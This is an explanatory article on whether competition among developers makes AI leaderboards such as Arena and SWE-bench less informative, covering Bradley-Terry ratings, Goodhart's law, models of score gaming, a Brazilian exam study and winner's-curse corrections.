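# Do rankings of AI systems lose meaning when developers compete for the top?

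## How AI systems are rated against each other

A relative rating is a score or position that shows how an AI system compares with other systems, rather than how good it is on a fixed scale. Most public comparisons of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use relative ratings. Developers also use them in training to teach a model which of two answers people prefer. In both cases, the rating is a proxy for the latent quality of the system or answer, meaning how useful, correct or safe it really is, which nobody observes directly. When developers build and choose systems to rate highly, the ratings may or may not become less informative about that quality.

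### Votes, tests and preference models

The best-known rankings come from pairwise votes. A person reads two answers to the same prompt, from two different systems, and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns many of these votes into a single ranked list. The main example is Arena, a public website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena.

A leaderboard for a fixed test gives every system the same questions and ranks the systems by the share they answer correctly. Familiar examples are MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A system's percentage doesn't depend on how other systems score, but its position does, and few readers could tell what 85% on MMLU means in practice without seeing other systems' scores. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper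 that introduced the voting site, grants that such tests are inexpensive to run and reproducible. It objects that the questions are not open-ended, that a fixed set of questions can become contaminated over time, and that many complex tasks have no agreed right answer to mark against.

A preference model, also called a reward model, is trained to score a chatbot's answers. Human raters, or another AI system, first choose between pairs of answers, and the model learns to predict their choices. The developer then uses its scores to train a chatbot, because no team of raters could judge every answer that training produces. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, since July 2026 the site has also ranked models with reward models that it built from its users' votes.

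### How Arena collects votes

A visitor to Arena types any prompt and gets two answers side by side, from models that the site picks and labels only as A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation, and then votes for one answer, calls it a tie, or marks both as bad. The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who already know which models they are judging do not count towards the ranking.

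Arena has voters compare models because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one marking scheme, as Chiang and colleagues argued at the start. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) supports their argument with 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. But in 2024, when most of these votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters became harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better, so comparisons from 2023 and 2024 mean more or less the same thing, although absolute marks from those years do not.

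Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the list. The site typically picks public models with equal probability but can show new and leading ones more often, and it reweights the votes to compensate. Since May 2026 it has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it converts into blind comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, those votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company that had supplied the earlier turns of the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

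Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, name several groups with a stake in that list: users choosing a model, organizations deciding what to buy, investors deciding which laboratories to fund, and researchers looking for methods worth copying. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores. Developers have another reason to pay attention to Arena, which also sells them evaluations and lets them test unreleased models under codenames.

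### From votes to points

The simplest ranking would list each model's share of wins. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain why this misleads: a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

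P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The probability depends only on the difference between a and b. It is 50% when they are equal and approaches 0% or 100% as the difference grows. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena previously used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both scores a little after every game. The blogger realcwl points out in *You Don't Know LMSYS* that Elo favours recent results, so the same votes in reverse order produce quite a different ranking. Bradley-Terry fits all the votes at once, so their order makes no difference.

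Strengths come out as small decimals, so Arena stretches them onto a chess-like scale by multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, which Arena calls a "purely cosmetic transformation". The factor of 400 applies to strengths in base-10 logarithms. For strengths in natural logarithms, as in the formula above, the factor is 400 / ln 10, or about 174. On the points scale the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

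where A and B are now the two point scores. Turned round, it gives the gap that corresponds to a win rate p:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

In March 2026 Hays and colleagues reported that Arena's 1st-ranked model won 58% of the time against its 20th, where evenly matched models would each win 50%. That win rate corresponds to a rating gap of about 56 points, calculated as 400 × log₁₀(0.58 / 0.42). By 18 November 2026 the gap on Arena's published list had narrowed to 39 points (1,526 against 1,487), which corresponds to a win rate of about 56%. A gap of 100 points corresponds to 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%.

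The accuracy of the strengths depends on the assumptions behind them, and Singh and colleagues set out three that matter here. The first is unbiased sampling, which means that the votes on a model must be a representative sample of how it fares. A developer that tests many variants in private and publishes only the luckiest violates this assumption. The second is transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Bradley-Terry requires something stricter, because the odds multiply. If A beats B 58% of the time and B beats C 58% of the time, the odds of A beating C must be 1.38 × 1.38, or a 66% chance. Real votes might not fit this pattern, since voters could prefer A to B for its brevity but C to A for its warmth. The third is that a chain of match-ups must link every model to every other. If two groups of models never met, even through intermediaries,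 the votes could not show how far one group stood above the other.

How evenly the votes are spread also matters. Researchers at the University of Michigan fitted several rating systems to part of two vote collections, one of them from Arena, and checked how well the rankings matched win rates in the votes they had held back. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry could be accurate, but only when each model had a similar number of comparisons, while Glicko, a system used in e-sports, coped better with uneven numbers. In July 2025 Arena introduced an improved weighting scheme that gives each battle less weight the more common battles of that kind are, which also widened the margins of error.

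### The same formula inside training

A preference model rests on the same equation, with answers in place of chatbots. Suppose that a preference model gives two answers to one prompt the scores r₁ and r₂. The predicted chance that a rater prefers the first answer is

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A score difference of 0.32 thus predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring response 58% of the time, the same rate as a gap of 56 Arena points, and a difference of 1 predicts 73%. The developer trains the preference model to assign the highest possible probability to the raters' actual choices, as Arena does when it fits strengths to votes.

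Arena estimates one strength for each model, and it can do so only from votes on that model. A preference model, by contrast, is a neural network that computes a score from the text of the prompt and the answer, so it can score an answer that no human has compared with another. Developers need this ability for training, but it also means that the scores can be wrong for answers unlike those the raters saw.

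### What a relative rating leaves out

Adding 100 to every strength in the Bradley-Terry formula leaves every predicted win rate the same, because the 100 cancels in the subtraction. The votes therefore don't determine the zero point of the scale, so someone has to choose it. Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero; requiring all the strengths to sum to zero, as Hays and colleagues suggest, works just as well. A preference model's scores are even less determined. Its training comparisons are between answers to the same prompt, so a different arbitrary constant can be added to the scores for each prompt. A bad answer can therefore get a high score if it is better than the other answers to its prompt.

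The ratings therefore don't show progress that all competitors make equally. If every developer replaced its model with one 50 points stronger, the new table would look just like the old one. The same would happen if every model became worse by the same amount. Progress shows up only when some unchanged model stays in the pool for comparison, and Arena has had many of those. Chen and colleagues estimate from Arena's votes that the average model of August 2024 would have scored about 78% against the average model of May 2023. Between two single models, that would be a gap of about 220 points. Over the same period, the share of "both are bad" votes across the site barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%, so that absolute measure alone would not have revealed the improvement.

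A model's rank also depends on which other models are competing. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship at the time, had fallen to 307th on Arena by November 2026 because stronger models had arrived. A model's score depends less on the competition than its rank does. If the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold, adding a model does not change the true gap between two older models, though it shifts their estimated scores somewhat because it adds noisy votes. Hays and colleagues prove that adding a copy of a model has only a small effect on any other model's chance of coming first, and that this effect shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of votes per pair. If the assumptions fail because some models do especially well against particular rivals, a change in the pool can move the gap between two older models however many votes there are.

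### Informational value

The informational value of a rating is how much a reader can learn from it about a system's underlying quality. A convenient measure is the chance that the higher-ranked of two systems is really better. At 50% the ranking is no better than a coin toss, and at 100% the order is always right.

The chance that one model is truly stronger than another differs from its win rate, because with enough votes even a tiny difference in strength can be very reliable. On 18 November 2026, Arena's top two models had 1,526 and 1,522 points, with margins of error of 10 and 5. A four-point gap predicts a win rate of 50.6%, but the chance that the leader was truly stronger was about 76%. This figure assumes that the margins are 95% intervals, as in the sample output for *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, that the two errors are independent, and that the pair was chosen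 in advance rather than because they ranked highest. For the 1st model against the 20th, the same calculation gives near certainty, even though the 1st won only about 56% of their meetings.

Arena gives a rough guide to this uncertainty by printing a "rank spread" next to each rank, showing the best and worst positions compatible with all the margins of error. It treats two models as tied when their spreads overlap. On 18 November, the leader's spread ran from 1st to 3rd. The 24th-ranked model, which had only about 4,000 votes, could have ranked anywhere from 9th to 50th.

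These margins account only for chance in the votes. A ranking can measure voters' preferences precisely and still be a poor guide to quality if voters prefer the wrong things. In Arena's first months, Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is decent evidence that voters' preferences matched quality at the time. It doesn't show whether this is still true after several years in which developers have studied what wins votes.

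If scores no longer match ability, the damage to a ranking depends on how evenly the scores are inflated. If every developer learned a trick that raised its score on a fixed test by ten points without improving its system, the scores would mislead anyone who read them as a level of ability. But the order would stay the same, and a buyer who took the top system would still get the best one. On Arena, a trick that added equally to every model's strength would not show in the ratings. If only one developer found the trick, the order could change. On the list of 18 November, 30 undeserved points would have moved the 20th model to 3rd place, past seventeen models, some or all of them better. Informational value, as used here, falls only when the order changes, so inflated scores do not by themselves prove that a ranking has stopped working. Evidence of inflation can be alarming to someone tracking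 progress and nearly irrelevant to someone choosing between two products.

It also matters whether developers select by a rating or train on it. A developer who selects makes several versions of a model and releases the one that rates highest. This doesn't change the versions, so the worst it can do is pick the wrong one. A developer who trains on the rating changes the model so that its answers score higher. Training can produce answers that no earlier version would have given, including answers that the preference model scores highly for bad reasons, and past some point quality can fall as the score rises. Developers use Arena's votes for both purposes. LMArena told its users in a message that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which models they release. When a developer tests an unreleased model on the site, Arena reports the results back privately and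 shares conversation data that the developer can use to improve the model.

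## The argument that competition makes rankings less informative

People often summarize the case against competitive rankings as the law that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. For AI systems, the full argument has four premises.

1. A system's rank tracks its latent quality only imperfectly.
2. Developers train their systems on whatever decides the rank, or use it to choose which systems to release.
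3. Some developers gain more by this than others, for reasons other than quality.
4. The organizers and readers of the ranking don't fully correct for those gains.

If all four premises are true, systems overtake one another for reasons unrelated to quality, and a reader who trusts the order is wrong more often. Few people would deny the first two for AI, since no set of votes or questions captures everything users need, and developers already train on Arena's votes and use them to select models. The premise that the gains are unequal is easier to doubt, and the one-line law omits it.

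### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. For example, a central bank might notice that inflation follows the money supply, then find that the pattern breaks once it tries to control inflation by changing the money supply.

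Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a broader claim in the same decade, arguably first. He held that the more officials base decisions on a number, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. He thought achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching but would lose their value once scores became the aim. He also described Soviet factories that made the largest nails when planners judged output by weight, and the smallest when planners counted items. But the census and the cost-of-living index seemed to him fairly resistant to this corruption, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

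The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had written about accountability. Her example, the closest of these to a ranking, is that the more an upper second-class degree becomes the normal expectation, the less well it distinguishes between students.

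*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) applies the same warning to search systems whose results a language model grades for relevance. It predicts that a system tuned to one such grader will score well with it but do worse by other measures or in actual use. It bases this on industry experience with older metrics, where systems tuned to a single measure of result quality could do worse on how often people clicked and how long they stayed. This experience makes the prediction reasonable, but it is not a measurement of what happens with AI graders.

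### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures called "Goodhart's law" into four variants. In each, someone wants a goal G but can't observe it, so they optimize a proxy M instead.

*Regressional Goodhart* can arise from noise alone. If M equals G plus a random error, the cases with the highest M tend to have both a high G and a lucky error, so G is predictably lower than M suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, gives the example of picking a basketball team on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable because no proxy is exact, but it is also the mildest. *Embedded Agency* points out that a reader can correct for it with Bayes' rule, by moving each score towards the average, and further if the score is noisier. When all the scores are equally noisy, this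 changes their levels but not their order, so the top candidate still has the highest expected G.

*Extremal Goodhart* happens when optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, an instrument may measure wind well in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits. This can happen even if the underlying relationship stays the same, because a straight line fitted to ordinary cases can miss a curve that matters only in extreme ones.

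El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between a goal and a measure changes as optimization of the measure gets stronger. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when further optimization is useless for the goal, and a strong one when it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. Long tails make failure more likely. A few hugely inflated scores damage a ranking more than small errors in every score, because the inflated entries collect at the top, where most readers look.

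In *causal Goodhart*, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Good grades and learning usually go together, but a teacher who just changes the grades doesn't help students learn more, even if the earlier correlation was real.

*Adversarial Goodhart* involves a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant doubt the history but keep the name "cobra effect" for incentives like this. The second party can also deliberately cause the other failures, for instance by seeking out extreme cases where the proxy is wrong.

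Competition on leaderboards best fits the adversarial variant, because developers know the measure and have their own reasons to want a high score. But inflated scores change the ranking only if some developers' scores are inflated more than others'. Likewise, a count of dead cobras would mislead the authorities about who hunted best only if some hunters bred more snakes than others.

### Natural action and gaming ability

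The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik model this difference in *Muddled Information* (2019). Each competitor in their model has two traits, a natural action and a gaming ability. The natural action is what the competitor would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, which for a test means the score without special effort to impress. Gaming ability is how easily the competitor can push the score above that level. An observer sees only the score, which mixes the two. Frankel and Kartik show that as the stakes rise, or as the score becomes easier to manipulate, the score reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

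A simple version of the model, from their *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), makes the mechanism easy to follow. Suppose that each extra point of score earns a competitor a reward of β. Pushing the score d points above its natural level costs d² / (2mγ), where γ is the competitor's gaming ability and m is how easy the score is to manipulate for everyone. The next point then costs about d / (mγ). The competitor goes on pushing until that cost equals the reward, which happens at d = mβγ. So

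score = natural action + mβ × gaming ability

The product s = mβ acts as the stakes. It multiplies gaming ability but not the natural action, so higher stakes shift the information in the score from the natural action to gaming ability.

For a worked example, let the natural action be latent quality itself:

score = quality + s × gaming ability

Suppose that both traits follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 0.5 for gaming ability, and that they are unrelated. Quality then spreads the scores out by the same amount whatever the stakes. Gaming spreads them by 0.5 at s = 1, by 1 at s = 2 and by 2 at s = 4. The correlation between score and quality is

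r = 1 / √(1 + 0.25 s²)

and for two competitors picked at random, the chance that the higher scorer is really better is 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π. The last two columns of the table drop the assumption that the traits are unrelated.

| Stakes (s) | Correlation of score with quality, traits unrelated | Higher scorer really better, traits unrelated | Same chance if the traits correlate at +0.5 | Same chance if the traits correlate at −0.5 |
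|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.89 | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 75% | 83% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 65% | 77% | 50% |

Each competitor's quality is the same in every row. The scores become a worse guide to quality only because gaming ability differs between competitors. If all competitors had the same gaming ability, their scores would rise by the same amount, and the ranking would be the same at stakes of 4 as at stakes of 0.

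There is an exception when the scale has a maximum. On a test marked out of 100%, equal gains push several systems to the top score, where the test can no longer separate them. Strathern's degree classes lose information in this way. Frankel and Kartik's 2020 slides on the same work also mention a limited range of scores as a separate source of information loss, one that doesn't require differences in gaming ability. Arena's points have no maximum, so a voting leaderboard doesn't have this problem.

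How quickly the ranking loses accuracy depends heavily on which developers are good at gaming. The loss is slow if better developers also tend to be better at gaming, perhaps because skilled engineers are good at both. It is fast if weaker developers game more, perhaps because they have no other way to the top, and at stakes of 4 the ranking in the table's last column is no more accurate than a coin toss. In the extreme case where higher quality always makes a higher score easier to get, competition doesn't make the ranking less informative. Everyone exaggerates, but the best exaggerate most, so an observer can still work out each competitor's quality from the score. Frankel and Kartik trace this result to Michael Spence's signalling theory of 1973.

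In their slides, Frankel and Kartik count a competitor's private gain from a better result and its willingness to cheat, as well as its skill, among the things that make it good at gaming. For AI developers, this could cover how many private variants they can afford to test, how much their next funding round depends on a ranking, and any scruples about training for it. Developers probably differ in these respects. Whether they differ enough to change the order depends on how large the differences are compared with the spread in real quality, which can't be determined from the model. If quality were spread twice as widely in the worked example, stakes of 4 would do no more damage than stakes of 2 do in the table.

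### Whether readers can correct for it

A reader who knows about gaming can discount the scores. In the model, this helps indirectly. Cutting every score difference in half doesn't change the ranking, but it reduces the reward for a higher score, so competitors game less.

Suppose in the worked example that m is 4, so the score is easy to manipulate. A naive reader takes scores at face value and rewards each point in full, so β is 1, the stakes are 4, and the order is right 65% of the time. After noticing that high scorers disappoint, the reader trusts the scores less. Competitors then game the scores less, the scores become more informative, and the reader adjusts again. This process can settle where the reader credits half of each score difference. The stakes are then 2, half is the correct discount for the scores those stakes produce, and the order is right 75% of the time.

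The reader could do still better by committing in advance to a rule that gives the scores less weight than they deserve, which is the main result of *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In this example, the best fraction to credit is about 0.42, which lowers the stakes to 1.67 and makes the order right 78% of the time. But the reader has to keep to the rule even after competitors have responded to the weaker incentive, when the scores are more reliable than the rule allows for and it becomes tempting to trust them more.

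A large search engine might manage this with its own results, but the readers of an AI leaderboard probably can't. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single bank that deliberately underused credit scores would just lose business to its rivals. Similarly, a company choosing a chatbot has no reason to ignore good evidence to make the ranking more reliable for everyone else. Competition among readers therefore pushes towards an outcome where everyone discounts the ranking correctly but the loss of information remains.

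*Muddled Information* adds that a score can become less informative for its existing users when new observers start to watch it, because the new audience raises the stakes. If investors begin to judge laboratories by a list that software developers had been using to pick a model, the list may become less informative for the software developers, even though neither their needs nor the voting has changed.

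To correct the order of the ranking, an organizer has to find out how much each competitor gained from gaming and subtract that amount from its score. This is much harder than applying the same discount to everyone, because developers' ability to game the ranking is private and they have little reason to disclose it.

### An exam that became more informative

The best evidence against the argument comes from Brazilian schools. In *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) studied the ENEM, a national exam for students finishing high school. The government created the exam in 1998 to compare schools and redesigned it in 2009 so that universities could use it for admissions. The new version had an essay and 180 multiple-choice questions in four subjects. Until then, the federal universities, which charge no tuition and are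 hard to get into, had set their own entrance exams. Some switched to the ENEM at once, and others took five years or more.

This was close to an experiment for the researchers. About 81% of federal university students attend a university in their home state, so the same exam could decide university admission in one state and matter mainly to the school's reputation in another. Many students took it even where it didn't affect admission, because it was still used to measure schools. Reyes and colleagues compared how results changed in each state as its universities switched, using data on roughly 2.5 million final-year students from schools that appeared in the government's performance reports every year from 2005 to 2015. They checked that the switch hadn't changed how many students took the exam or which schools they attended, and found no meaningful change in the students' backgrounds.

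The gaps widened, as critics of high-stakes tests would expect. For a move from no federal university places depending on the ENEM to all of them, the gap between private and public school students grew by 0.11 standard deviations, or 9%, and the gap between students from richer and poorer families grew by 0.09. Nearly all of this came from higher scores at private schools, while public school scores barely changed. The gap between students who had taken an exam preparation course and those who hadn't grew by 0.23, so coaching seems to explain much of the widening. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, the students differed in gaming ability, and higher stakes made that difference affect scores more.

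Yet the scores became better predictors of how students did afterwards. The correlation between a student's score and enrolling in college rose by 0.036, and with completing a degree by 2019 by 0.033. Among students who enrolled, the correlation with still being in college three years later rose by 23%, and with finishing within five years by 62%, though both correlations were low to begin with. The scores also became more predictive among students on the same programme, which counts against the explanation that higher scores helped students simply by getting them into better programmes. The results for wages were inconclusive because many of the students were still in college when the wage data ended.

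Reyes and colleagues see two reasons for the improvement. Family money helps students prepare for an exam and also helps them stay in college, so a score that reflects more of it better predicts who stays. When the researchers adjusted for private schooling, income, parents' education and race, the improvement shrank by 37% for three-year persistence and by 60% for finishing within five years. The remaining improvement suggests that scores also reflected effort or the capacity to learn. The private school students gained in all seven areas of mathematics rather than in a few coachable tricks, and across the exam they tended to gain most on the skills that best predicted persistence in college.

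It is debatable how far the result carries over to AI rankings. The improvements in correlation are small in absolute terms. When the researchers compared only students from the same high school, more than 80% of the improvement disappeared for persistence and degree completion among those who enrolled. Much of the new information may therefore have been about which school a student came from. The universities' own exams had also been competitive, and many students had already been preparing for them. The switch may have increased their preparation less than it redirected it towards an exam that the government had designed to match the school curriculum better. Students also faced new questions each year, which rewarded broad study in a way that a fixed test with public questions might not.

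Still, direct evidence like this on informational value is rare. Earlier research on schools had often found that gains on a high-stakes test didn't fully carry over to other tests, which is evidence of inflated scores. But according to Reyes and colleagues, nobody in that literature had used students' later outcomes to compare how informative high-stakes and low-stakes scores were.

### When gaming ability is worth knowing about

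The Brazilian result doesn't contradict Frankel and Kartik's theorem, which is about information on the natural action, here how students would score if nothing depended on their scores. A university cares more about how students will do at university, where they will again have to work for results that matter. If whatever makes students good at preparing also makes them good at studying, the university wants to know about part of their gaming ability.

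A change to the worked example shows how this can reverse the conclusion. Keep the same two unrelated traits, but suppose that the reader cares about their sum:

what the reader wants = natural action + gaming ability

With no stakes, the score reflects only the natural action, and the higher scorer is really better 85% of the time. At stakes of 1, the score happens to match exactly what the reader wants, and the order is always right. At higher stakes, gaming ability counts for too much, and the order is right only 90% of the time at stakes of 2 and 80% at stakes of 4. From stakes of about 2.7 upwards, the reader would be better off with no competition. Some competition can therefore make a ranking more informative, even if a lot of competition makes it less informative.

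Frankel and Kartik anticipated this. They note in their slides that the argument reverses for an observer who wants to know about gaming ability, and that an observer who cares about both traits should respond more strongly to the scores once gaming ability matters enough.

For AI rankings, the third premise therefore has to be about particular advantages. A large engineering team may give a developer more attempts at a high score, but it may also give customers better support and faster fixes. A ranking that partly reflects team size isn't obviously worse for a buyer who wants those things. Knowing which style of answer voters reward, or having seen the test questions in advance, is much less likely to help a customer.

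## Luck at the top of a ranking

A ranking can put the wrong system first even if nobody games it. A test has a limited number of questions and a voting site a limited number of votes, so every score is partly luck. The top system has usually had some good luck, which makes it look better than it is.

Economists call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the company that most overestimates the field tends to bid the highest. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of drilling leases in Alaska, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. It also reports that in auction experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

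### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose that each model's score is its quality plus an error, and that the errors average zero. Each score is then unbiased: if the organizers repeated the test many times with fresh questions, a model's average score would equal its quality. But the highest score is biased upward. It is at least as high as the score of the truly best model, whichever that is, so on average it is at least as high as that model's quality. The winner's quality can't be higher than the best model's. On average, therefore,

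winning score ≥ quality of the best model ≥ quality of the winner

The two ends are equal only if luck can never change who comes first.

The gap is largest when the models are equally good, because luck alone then decides which one ranks first. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 10 scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true level. The gap grows slowly as more models compete, to 1.87 standard deviations for 20 models and 2.25 for 50.

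If ten coding models would each solve 79% of all the tasks a test might contain, and each takes a test of 500 tasks, the standard deviation of each score is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500), or 1.82 percentage points. The top score will average 1.54 standard deviations above 79%, or 81.8%, and the bottom score will average 76.2%. That is a spread of more than five points between equally good models. On 500 new tasks, the winner's score would be expected to fall back to 79%.

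Real models tend to solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones, which makes the bias smaller. If the 500 tasks happen to be easier than usual, all ten scores rise together, and this helps no model to win. Only the luck that models don't share can change the order. If the results of every pair of models have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is

1.54 × 1.82 × √(1 − ρ)

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) derives a correlation of 0.36 from published data on how often leading image classifiers agree. That correlation lowers the winner's excess in the example from 2.8 points to 2.2, and a correlation of 0.75 would lower it to 1.4.

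Real differences in quality also reduce the bias, because weak models rarely get lucky enough to win. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated testing 1,000 classifiers on 3,000 examples, where the best classifier had a true accuracy of 90%. When all the classifiers were equally good and independent, the winning score averaged 91.7%. When they differed in quality and tended to get the same examples right, it averaged 91.0%.

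Luck can also hide real progress. Møllersen and Holsbø added a better classifier to the simulation with equal classifiers. Its true accuracy was about 91.1%, enough to count as a statistically significant improvement, but it had only a 10% chance of matching the top score expected from the thousand weaker classifiers.

### Estimating quality from a lucky score

The Bayesian correction for luck, which moves each score towards the average, has a simple formula. If true quality varies across models with a standard deviation of τ, and luck has a standard deviation of σ, the best estimate is

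estimated quality = average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (score − average)

This is called shrinkage. Suppose the average score is 75% and τ and σ are both 1.8 points. The fraction is then one half, so a model that scored 79% probably has a quality of about 77%. If τ were three times as large, the estimate would be 78.6%. If all the models were equally good, τ would be zero and every estimate would be 75%.

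τ has to be estimated from the scores, whose variance should be τ² + σ². Møllersen and Holsbø applied a version of this method to a public contest with 3,558 teams and 13,840 test examples. The method lowered the estimate for the best team from 91.16% to 90.50%. The ordinary margin of error around the winning score included 921 teams.

Shrinkage can also improve the order of a ranking when some scores are noisier than others. *Decision System Engineering* gives an example from Pennsylvania, where six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3% of schools, about four times their share of all schools. Small schools have noisier averages, so they are more likely to end up at the extremes. Similarly, a model that has just entered Arena with 1,000 votes has a noisier score than a rival with 30,000 votes, so its score should be shrunk more.

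### Correcting a leaderboard for luck

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the winner's curse on 14 AI benchmarks. ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art", the best result so far.) Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. Each entry combines a language model with software that lets it edit and run code. The method works on the published results alone:

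1. Arrange the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model.
2. Draw some of the rows at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. For a test of N tasks, the number of draws m is N to the power 0.9, which is 268 for 500 tasks.
3. Rank the models on the drawn tasks alone. For each position, record how far the model there scores above its own result on the full test.
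4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess for each position.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because luck is larger in a smaller sample, and subtract the result from the published score at that position.

Each model's score on the full test serves as its true score, so the excess from a lucky draw can be measured directly. Drawing whole rows preserves the tendency of models to succeed on the same tasks.

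The usual version of this technique, called the bootstrap, draws as many rows as the table has. The published gaps between close models are partly luck, and a full-sized draw gives them too much weight. A smaller draw is noisier, so close models swap places about as often as they would if they were equal. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, smaller draws removed about 85% of the winner's average bias, compared with 68% for full-sized draws.

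The same draws show how secure each rank is. Xu and colleagues count how often each model lands in each position and report an interval of ranks that contains at least 80% of its results. They then go down the list, adding models to a tier as long as all the intervals in it share at least one rank.

The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population and that the set of models is fixed. The proof that it removes most of the bias on a large enough test also assumes that the models fall into groups of exactly equal quality, with clear gaps between them. Xu and colleagues call this an idealization. This assumption can make the correction too large when the winner is well ahead. In an example with two models whose true scores were 50% and 60%, the winner's real bias was under 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18.

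To check the method on real data, they split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranked the models on one half, and scored the same models on the other. They did this 200 times for each benchmark. The winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks before correction and 0.73 after. The correction is much less effective for any single winner. In the simulation, where the true scores were known, the typical error in the winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction subtracts the average amount of luck, and a particular model may have had more or less than that.

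The February 2026 results for SWE-bench Verified covered 173 entries, two of which tied for first place with 79.2%. The method lowers both scores by 0.90 points, to 78.3%. Each leader came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed entry did so in 26%. The leaders' rank intervals run from 1st to 6th, and 13 entries share the top tier. With 95% intervals instead of 80% intervals, the top tier grows to 24 entries.

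The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the increases were smaller than the 0.90-point adjustment. Such small increases call for caution, but they aren't necessarily false, because luck had usually inflated the previous record too. On the February list, luck inflated the leading scores more than the differences between them. The adjustment lowers the top score by 0.90 points but narrows the gap between 1st and 5th place only from 2.40 to 2.13 points.

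The adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across the 14 benchmarks and exceeded one point in seven of them. At least two models shared the top tier in 12 of the benchmarks. The table gives six examples from Xu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instructions | Following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
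| Tau2 Airline | Airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | Telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Answers to general instructions | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| WildBench | Prompts in the style of real users | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |

The two tests with only 50 tasks have the largest adjustments. The inflation from luck shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the inflation to half a point, and 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

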